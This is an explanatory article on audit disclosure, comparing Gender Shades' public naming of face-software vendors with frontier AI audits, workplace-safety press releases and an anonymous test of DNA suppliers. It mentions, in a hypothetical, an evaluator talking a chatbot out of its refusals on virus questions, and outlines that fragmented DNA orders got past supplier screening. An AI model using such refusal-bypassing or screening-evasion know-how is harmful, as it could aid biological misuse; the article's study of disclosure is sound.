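# Public naming of audited firms and secrecy of hazardous audit findings

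## What publishing an audit does, and why some findings are withheld

Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) are outside checks on what a product does or on how its maker manages risk. Some auditors publish nearly everything they find, while others publish little because some of their findings could help someone do harm. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It listed three companies by name with their error rates, so any reader could see which company's product failed most often and on which groups of people.

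Tests of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon are made public as scores. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, runs a public dashboard with the scores of models from nine companies. The questions range from general biology to what SecureBio, reporting on an unreleased model, called "practical troubleshooting of weaponizable agents". According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, several of the tests are non-public, including the World Class Bio benchmark. Developers also publish such scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers a test about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Readers can learn which company's model did well, but they can't see the questions or answer key of a non-public test.

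An accountability audit is an outside test of a product whose results the tester publishes to get the maker to change the product. Gender Shades is the standard example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on non-public information. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator is any outside body that tests a model or reviews a developer, whether or not it has an auditor's formal duties. At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user.

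Anyone who tests a product on open sale can publish the results without permission, but auditors who read a developer's internal records do so on agreed terms, which usually cover what they may publish.

### What publication does

A company that learns of a weakness in private can weigh the cost of repair against the chance that anyone will notice. Once customers and reporters know, delay also harms the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that if nobody outside hears of a review, the developer faces no public pressure to deal with even serious concerns.

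Published results also let buyers compare firms. Few enterprises or government agencies can test a frontier model themselves, and a shared independent assessment means they don't have to. Brundage and colleagues argue that without one, the market tends towards adverse selection, because buyers cannot tell a developer that pays for careful safety work from a less careful rival that makes the same claims at lower cost.

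Publishing an audit's method also lets outsiders rerun the test, find scoring mistakes, or notice that the evaluator asked the wrong question. Legislators and courts need a public record too. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying a frontier model, so a company that adopts one today could later be found negligent. Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to serve as evidence that the company took care, but a published finding of a known, unrepaired fault would be equally useful as evidence against the company.

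Different uses of an audit require different information. Putting pressure on a firm takes little more than its name and a verdict. To compare firms, readers need several firms' names and their scores on the same test. To check the findings, they need the method and preferably the raw results. A court can sometimes use evidence the public never sees, because a judge can order that it be kept confidential.

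### Four reasons for secrecy

The general term for the danger in publishing is information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause harm. The definition is deliberately broad. Bostrom's examples range from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to the spoiled ending of a film, and include damage to a company's competitive position and reputation. A developer that calls a passage hazardous therefore explains little unless it also says whom the passage would harm and how.

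For audits, four reasons need separating.

Publishing some findings may help attackers. A laboratory protocol, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals or a description of a gap in a security system makes an adversary stronger, which Bostrom classifies as an enemy hazard. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models (their accounts of how an attacker might proceed) for this reason.

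The content of a finding may reveal trade secrets. An evaluator inside a developer may see training pipelines and the simulated environments in which a model learns, which competitors would also like to see. Publishing these details would directly harm the firm. The public also has some interest in protecting these secrets, though a weaker one. Bostrom points out that firms which cannot protect their discoveries capture less of the benefit of their research.

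Publication may also spoil a test for reuse. If a test's questions and answers get into the text that models are trained on, a later model can score well from memory. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's test material without consent. They also suggest that evaluators plant canary data, distinctive strings that help detect later whether a model has trained on the test. In biology, they add, the answer key may itself be unfit for wide publication, so evaluators can have two reasons to withhold it.

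A finding may also simply embarrass the firm. Bostrom lists embarrassment as a separate hazard and notes that it can cost companies billions of dollars. Charnock and colleagues give a plausible example in which there is pressure to omit a near miss from an audit because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness.

An outsider who cannot read a withheld passage cannot tell which of the four reasons applies, and any explanation generally comes from the party that asked for the cut. The reasons also overlap. A description of a gap in a developer's monitoring would both help an attacker and embarrass the developer, so the developer could truthfully cite the first reason and omit the second. Bostrom, who takes the hazards seriously, still warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when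 insiders argue for secrecy.

Contracts can limit redactions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has proposed that a developer may redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues endorse limits of this kind and want evaluators to state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the conclusions still hold, but it doesn't explain why the text was removed, and readers have to trust an evaluator who has seen it.

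### The parts of a finding

An audit's results have several parts, and it helps to consider separately whether to publish each one. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot from an invented company, Corvane, 200 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses, and also tries to talk it out of its refusals.

| Part of the finding | In the example | What an attacker gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's name | Corvane | Usually nothing; sometimes a choice of tool |
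| The fact of the test | The evaluator tested the chatbot in March | Almost nothing |
| The verdict | The chatbot gives a novice meaningful help | A hint that this route is worth trying |
| The measurements | 140 correct answers out of 200; refusals failed in 9 of 10 attempts | A rough idea of how reliable the help is |
| The method and raw material | Questions, answer key, successful prompts, transcripts | Something close to instructions |

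Most of the hazard is in the last row, the transcripts and prompts. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, meaning that the specific content can cause harm. The verdict and score carry a smaller risk. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, and that drawing attention to a potent method can add to the danger even when the method is already public. A favourable verdict carries hardly any risk of either sort. If evaluators decide what to publish by hazard alone, the record will be lopsided, because they will sometimes have to withhold bad news but never good news.

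The firm's name is normally the safest part of a finding to publish and the part that puts the most pressure on the firm to act. It becomes hazardous when the evaluator has compared several products and the fault has not been fixed. If four chatbots refuse to help with a virus and Corvane's does not, publishing the name shows malicious readers which one to use. Bostrom describes an adversary as having to search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and the name shortens that search.

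How much a published name shortens the search for a vulnerable product depends on the product. Someone can try five chatbots in an afternoon, so the name saves an hour or two. It saves much more effort when each attempt costs money or risks discovery, as with an order to a supplier of dangerous materials. If the name is published after the fault is fixed, it no longer leads to a product that can be exploited. The exception is a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, since copies of the faulty version stay in circulation.

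Keeping a firm anonymous is also difficult. If an evaluator publishes passes for four of five known firms, readers can infer that the fifth did not pass.

SecureBio's dashboard links model companies to scores in dangerous fields, so an attacker could in principle use it to pick the most knowledgeable model. But capability in biology tends to follow general capability, which is already public, and a knowledge score does not show whether the product on sale will refuse the attacker's request. A ranking of the models with the weakest refusals would help an attacker much more.

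### How much to disclose

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to that of employees. The levels fit other audits too.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public does not even learn that a review happened. This exposes no vulnerabilities and may make developers more willing to agree to a review, but it provides no public accountability. The next level is a statement that the review occurred, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. Readers may take unjustified comfort from this, since a developer can host a review and fail it. A summary report adds the scope, the main findings, the evaluators' access, the limits of the work and the recommendations, but little of the supporting evidence. A detailed report includes the methods and the evidence, so readers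 can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, but it takes longer to clear for publication and risks exposing more.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights for the developer and editorial control for the evaluator. They also describe an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the review become public. A contract with that clause guarantees publication of only the purpose and dates, even if it calls for a report.

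On this scale, the audited firm is named at the second level and the evidence is published only at the last. This order suits a review of one developer, but the scale has no level for a study that publishes its full method and measurements without naming the firms whose products it tested.

### Whether a trusted auditor is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose that when some evidence must stay private, a trustworthy outsider should read it and report back. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and the rest take expertise to interpret. They expect the confidential share to grow. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where no outsider can test them, and may publish less about safeguards as criminals and states learn to exploit what is public.

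Under this scheme, the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public gets a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Disputes over redactions go to arbitration. Companies already open their books to financial auditors and their networks to hired penetration testers on similar terms.

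This requires trusting the auditor instead of the developer, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such trust has failed before, as at Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors. They therefore call for limits on an auditor's financial ties to its clients and for an oversight body that can inspect audits, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their verdicts as possible. Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an evaluator that has reviewed developers from the inside, and writes about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so an auditor's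 verdict would rest on judgement calls that no reader could inspect. If the evidence were published, competitors could copy safety practices that work, scientists outside the industry could join the argument over standards, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier audits yet exist. A verdict of "passed" is much less useful when the auditor had to devise the test during the audit than when everyone agrees on the test.

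Cotra has also seen how secrecy can hamper the evaluator. In a companion post, *total research transparency would be nice*, she recalls that for months during METR's 2026 review of several developers, only a tiny group inside METR could see all the evidence. Once the redactions were done and the group could talk to more of its peers, considerations came up that it had missed.

Cotra accepts that full openness is out of reach because of limited capacity and companies' intellectual property. Weapons tests add a harder obstacle, because the transcripts that would let an outside scientist form an independent view would also be useful to an attacker. The methods for these tests are no more settled than those for other tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that one of its virology tests measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. Estimating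 the danger from a score takes judgement, so a reader who has only the score must rely on someone else's estimate.

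## How Gender Shades named three companies and what they changed

Joy Buolamwini started testing face software because a commercial program had trouble with her face. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she was building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads, and MIT News traces the audit to a flaw she found in the face tracking. Buolamwini (2019) recalled in written testimony to Congress, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, that such software detected her only when she wore a white mask.

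One person's experience does not show how often a product fails or which people it fails on. To measure this in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first had to build a new set of test faces.

### The faces and the task

Most people in the existing test sets had light skin. Buolamwini and Gebru found that they made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of Adience, a set for testing age and gender software. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were dark-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

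The replacement consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations tend to have either dark or light skin. Politicians are also public figures, and government websites offer their portraits under permissive licences. The portraits are an easy test because the lighting is steady and the sitters cooperate, so Gender Shades predicted higher error rates on everyday photographs.

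Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits for gender and skin type. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance. They classified skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Gender Shades used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin colours. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people.

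The task, gender classification, allows only two answers, "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru point out that this leaves out transgender people, and that no vendor explained whether its product was meant to identify gender or biological sex. But a two-way answer is easy to score, and random guessing would be right half the time.

All three vendors sold gender classification through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer send images to the vendor's computers and get labels back. Gender Shades included Microsoft and IBM for their market share. It added Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work best on people from the region where they were developed. The tests ran in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

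| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. For women with the darkest skin, the error rate reached 47% in one case, according to Buolamwini's testimony, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. A buyer who saw only the last column would have missed this and thought all three products usable.

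Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the African portraits were generally of lower resolution than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, and Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker women but made no mistakes on men or lighter women. Gender Shades notes that skin colour itself might not have caused the errors, because dark skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the vendors' training data.

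### Private notice before public names

The vendors received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when *The New York Times* reported the results, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. This followed the practice in software security of telling the maker about a flaw before telling the public, and setting a publication date.

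IBM was the fastest to respond, releasing a new version 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. An IBM representative later spoke of "a very fruitful relationship", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019), while Microsoft declined to comment and Megvii did not immediately reply. Megvii looks like the least responsive of the three, but the comparison of the companies' statements covered only English-language sources.

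IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper article, so it had almost certainly begun work before it was publicly named. At that point it had a private report and knew that publication was coming. The threat of being named may have had as much effect as the naming. Nobody can tell from this case what a confidential report with no publication date would have achieved, because no vendor received one.

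### The second test

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) set out to measure the effect of publishing Gender Shades. On 21 August 2018 they ran the same portraits through the three named products and two that the first audit had left out. The two additions were Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police forces, and a product from Kairos, a small face recognition company whose founder had responded publicly to Gender Shades. No company had received the portraits since the first audit, although the 2018 paper contained enough detail for a determined vendor to rebuild the set.

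| Product | Named in 2018 | Error on darker women, May 2017 | Error on darker women, August 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, the largest improvement for any group. Error rates across all faces also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the vendors had not improved results for darker women by worsening them for other people. Amazon and Kairos, whose products were not in the first audit, had the highest error rates in the second. Their products misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker women, respectively, and no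 lighter men.

The size of IBM's improvement depends on which answers are counted. IBM had run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, counting only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and measured 16.97%. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores had been lowest for darker women, so excluding uncertain answers probably excludes more answers for them than for any other group. A customer whose system needs an answer for every face would see an error rate closer to the higher figure.

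### What five companies can show

The numbers are consistent with companies fixing the problems an audit names them for while their rivals do nothing, but other explanations also fit.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31% in August 2018, but it might have fallen from, say, 50% the year before, or it might have risen. Raji and Buolamwini could measure improvement only for the three companies they had named, so they could compare the other two only on their error rates in August 2018, not on how fast they had improved. Those rates were similar to the named companies' rates a year earlier.

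The companies were also not randomly assigned to the named and unnamed groups. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked large vendors with public demonstrations. The follow-up added Amazon because of its business with police and Kairos because it had engaged with the first study, so that study had some influence on Kairos too. Even with random assignment, five companies would be too few. If naming made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten.

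The sample size is less of a concern. Amazon's product mislabelled about 85 of some 270 darker-skinned women and Microsoft's mislabelled about four, a gap too wide to be due to chance in the choice of portraits.

Timing complicates the before-and-after comparison. The two tests were fifteen months apart, but the vendors had known of the first results for only eight of those months. Face software was improving generally, so some of the gain may have come before the vendors learned of the results.

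There is good reason to think the audit prompted at least two of the repairs. IBM and Microsoft cited it in their announcements, and the gains were largest in the group it had singled out, although accuracy for lighter men could not have risen much because the products already classified nearly all of them correctly. For Megvii, the only evidence is the timing. The second test cannot separate the effect of publishing names from the effect of giving a company a clear description of its fault.

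### Amazon's objections

The second test, published in January 2019, also named Amazon. The company responded the next day in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, where Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the research misleading.

Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, for example as male or smiling, instead of facial recognition, which matches a face against others and which police use to look for a suspect. Amazon built the two on different technology and different data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same criticism of the newspaper coverage. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported Buolamwini's reply that any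 system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search.

Amazon was right that a gender error rate is not a false-match rate, but the wider worry about bias in facial recognition turned out to be justified for the industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms at matching one photograph to another. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

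Wood also objected that the paper gave no confidence threshold, and said that police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. But a spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office, an Amazon customer, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini noted that the software can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

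Finally, Wood said the researchers had used an old version. Amazon had significantly improved the software in November 2018, and its own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images across six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in gender accuracy. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version and pointed out that outsiders could not examine Amazon's images.

In April 2019, twenty-six researchers published a rebuttal of Amazon's response and called on the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business.

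### Whether companies fixed only what was tested

In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran a third audit, *Saving Face*, which settled part of the argument. They tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and scored five tasks instead of one. The figures below are gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled best and worst.

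| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Amazon's product now made almost no errors on gender, which supports Wood's claim about the newer versions. But Amazon says the big update came two months before Raji and Buolamwini published their paper. If so, publication cannot have caused it. Amazon was under other pressure by then, because the American Civil Liberties Union had reported in 2018 that Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

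Clarifai's gap in error rates between men and women was about as wide as Microsoft's had been in 2017. More than a year after the first audit, a product that nobody had publicly tested for this fault was still being sold with it.

People usually quote the results on age. Microsoft and Amazon had closed the gap on the task for which auditors had named them, but both had a gap of about 29 points on age classification, which nobody had audited. Raji and colleagues suggest that such audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks on which they are publicly tested.

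The hedge is justified. Age is harder to guess than gender, and Amazon's product was right only 58% of the time even though answers within eight years counted as correct. Clarifai, which no one had audited before, had a much smaller gap on age than either of the named companies. The celebrities in the four groups also differed in age, with lighter women averaging 32 and darker men 41, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. There is no earlier age test of the same products, so the gap may have been shrinking. The study does establish that a good result on one task does not predict results on the others.

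This matters because several legislative proposals recommended using audit results, such as those of Gender Shades, as conditions for approving face software or suspending its use. Raji and colleagues warned against that because they thought an audit could justify holding a product back, but passing one could not justify selling it. They also questioned whether gender classification was worth perfecting, since it can harm people even when it works.

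### Withdrawals and pauses

Some companies responded by making their products harder to test. In September 2019 IBM removed its facial recognition features from its public API, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the second audit named it. Withdrawal keeps developers from building on a flawed product, but as Raji and colleagues note, business customers may keep using the software while outside auditors lose access to it.

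The larger withdrawals came in June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2022, Microsoft announced that its face service would retire age labels and the gender labels that the first audit had tested.

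The protests were the immediate cause of the 2020 decisions, but the audits had supplied much of the material for the earlier campaign. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In May 2019, Buolamwini had asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption. She testified that even the improved products still did worst on women of colour, and that even a difference of a few percentage points affects many people when a system scans millions of faces. She also argued that accurate software could be abused.

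### Stronger evidence from workplace safety

A better test of what publicity does comes from outside AI. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In 2009 it adopted a common rule that its regional offices would send a press release about an employer to local newspapers and trade publications when a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

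Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff in place of random assignment. A factory fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not try to stay just below it. If workplaces near the first factory later break fewer rules than workplaces near the second, the publicity is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

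OSHA followed its rule loosely, and the calculation has to allow for that. In Johnson's main sample, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average when the fine was just over the line. Since only about a quarter of the crossings produced an extra press release, the effect of one press release is about four times as large:

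0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The average was 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, but the effect is very unlikely to be zero. It weakened with distance and was still measurable within 50 kilometres. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) put the number at "at least 40", so it depends heavily on the assumptions.

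These effects are on the neighbours of the employer named in the press release. The evidence for an effect on the employer itself is weaker. Its violations also fell, but once Johnson excluded inspections that followed a complaint or an accident, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

If naming one company also prompts its competitors to improve, Amazon and Kairos were a poor comparison group for the face audits. Any improvement they made in response to Gender Shades would have narrowed the gap between named and unnamed companies and hidden part of the effect of publication. But Amazon had less to fear than factories near one that OSHA had named, because OSHA can inspect and fine those factories too, while the two academics behind Gender Shades had no power to fine anyone and no schedule of future tests.

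Johnson found no improvement after a press release in areas with few unionised workplaces. Where unions were stronger, violations fell by about 1.8 per inspection, probably because workers used the news to bargain for safer conditions. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied the same cutoff and found about 15% more whistleblower tips at nearby workplaces in the same industry, so each press release also brought regulators new information. According to Johnson, quoted by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former OSHA director that their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

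Naming does not always have this effect. Since 2011 the US Department of Education has published lists of the colleges whose prices rose fastest. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared institutions on either side of the cutoff for inclusion and found no consistent effect on prices or enrolment. A listed college faced no penalty, and its students could not easily move elsewhere. The companies selling face software had customers who could switch, and Amazon also had shareholders and researchers who were prepared to organise.

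### Why it was safe to publish the names

Buolamwini and Gebru could publish the companies' names, the scores and a full account of the method because none of it was much use to an attacker. Knowing that IBM's product mislabels a third of dark-skinned women helps someone judge its quality but gives them no new way to hurt those women. The main risk in releasing the test faces was that vendors would train on them and spoil the next audit.

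The products were also publicly available for purchase, so no contract gave IBM or Microsoft any influence over the results. Such audits still carry some legal risk, because an auditor may breach a product's terms of service or break US computer misuse law.

The vendors could also repair the fault quickly because they ran the software on their own computers, although Buolamwini's question to Amazon about old versions shows that a new release does not reach every customer at once. IBM released its first repair within ten weeks. IBM later removed face recognition from its public API, and Kairos raised its prices. Publishing the error rates was still as harmless as before, but outsiders could no longer measure them on the same terms.

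## An audit of DNA suppliers that named none of them

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence, the string of letters that spells out a gene, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. An order typically costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostics and gene therapies. But a virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and the codes of many dangerous viruses are free online, so a customer could order the parts of one. Many suppliers therefore screen orders by comparing each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. Members of the industry's trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), have screened sequences at their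 own expense for nearly two decades.

### The test of 38 suppliers

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) tested whether voluntary screening would stop an unqualified customer from buying the DNA of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first reported the result in May 2024. They ordered fragments of the virus's DNA from 38 suppliers, and also ordered fragments of the gene for the toxin ricin from some of them. They ordered under a pseudonym, as a customer who had no publications in molecular biology and worked at a nonprofit with an office but no laboratory.

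| Round | Suppliers | Number tested | Number that shipped influenza fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Outside the trade body | 25 | 24 |
| First | Trade body members | 13 | 12 |
| Second | US suppliers outside the trade body | 8 | 8 |

The paper doesn't name the 13, but the magazine Quillette (2026) reports that they belonged to the IGSC. Only one of the 36 suppliers that shipped in the first round asked for proof that a third party had approved the work. That supplier had recognised the ricin but sent the influenza fragments without comment.

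Esvelt told a US Senate committee that the FBI had approved the test and that neither the team nor the companies had broken any law (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). US rules on dangerous pathogens cover intact DNA that can produce the 1918 virus, but not fragments of it. A skilled person would still have to join the fragments and grow a live virus from them. The team tried only the joining step, using harmless stand-ins.

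Edison and colleagues designed the orders so that any supplier following 2010 federal guidance could detect them, but for most suppliers that shipped, they could not tell whether the company had missed the sequences or had noticed them and shipped anyway. Several IGSC members later told the team that they had noticed. These companies had shipped because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself, and they could not know what the customer was buying elsewhere. The team also left out Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40% of the world market, so the main result, that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped, does not describe the whole industry.

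Neither the paper nor the testimony names a supplier, though names are usually the safest part of a finding to disclose. The paper does outline how the team got its orders past screening, and the method is usually the most hazardous part. Edison and colleagues justify this openness by arguing that better safeguards won't be adopted without public discussion. More than 90 days before going public, they told the suppliers about the findings and about a free screening system that could already detect every technique they had used. They don't explain why they left out the names, though they blame the law more than the companies.

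### What the suppliers did next

The second round tested whether a private warning had worked. The team's law enforcement contacts had indicated when they expected to have spoken to each supplier. Several weeks after that, the team ordered influenza fragments from eight US suppliers outside the IGSC, this time without any disguise. All eight shipped the fragments, and none asked for authorisation, checked the customer's identity or reported the order.

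Unlike the vendors in Gender Shades, the eight DNA suppliers were not going to be publicly named, so they had less reason to hurry. When the team went public, it described only the industry as a whole.

This suggests that anonymous reporting fails to move firms, but the evidence is thin. The team contacted only eight suppliers, all from outside the group with the longest record of screening, and gave them only a few weeks to set up customer checks. It also had only its contacts' word that the conversations would take place. The two kinds of repair also differ commercially, since IBM's fix improved its product, while a DNA supplier that starts questioning customers may lose some of them. Several IGSC members told Edison and colleagues that they could not ask for authorisation without losing business to less careful rivals.

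Legal and financial pressure seems to have worked better. In 2024 France publicised a rule that covers some DNA fragments from dangerous pathogens and carries criminal liability. Edison and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that suppliers serving French researchers then adopted screening tools they had earlier declined even for free. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants.

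### What the government did next

Esvelt told the Senate committee that the IGSC, the suppliers' trade body, had asked Congress to regulate its members. He said the members do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people but have nobody to tell them which projects are legitimate.

The first federal requirement came too early for the published result to have caused it. The White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, a week before the date on the MIT report. The framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening practices, but suppliers only had to state that they did. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that this had left dangerous gaps and called for audits and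 test orders.

In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a verified system, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and send test orders to the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private buyers,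 and NIST's work under it depends on available money. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market.

It is hard to say how much the MIT figure contributed to this, but at most it strengthened a case that legislators and officials were already hearing. Edison and colleagues had called for regular test orders, which the new policy includes, but so had ARI and others. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents. The policy works through research funding, whereas the team's main proposal was to extend the pathogen rules to fragments.

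Esvelt welcomed the policy as a start that would make misuse harder but regretted that it applied only to federally funded researchers, according to Wang Fang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA").

### A test of the screening software

A second audit, the Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), looked at the software that suppliers use to check orders. It tested whether AI protein-design programs could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them.

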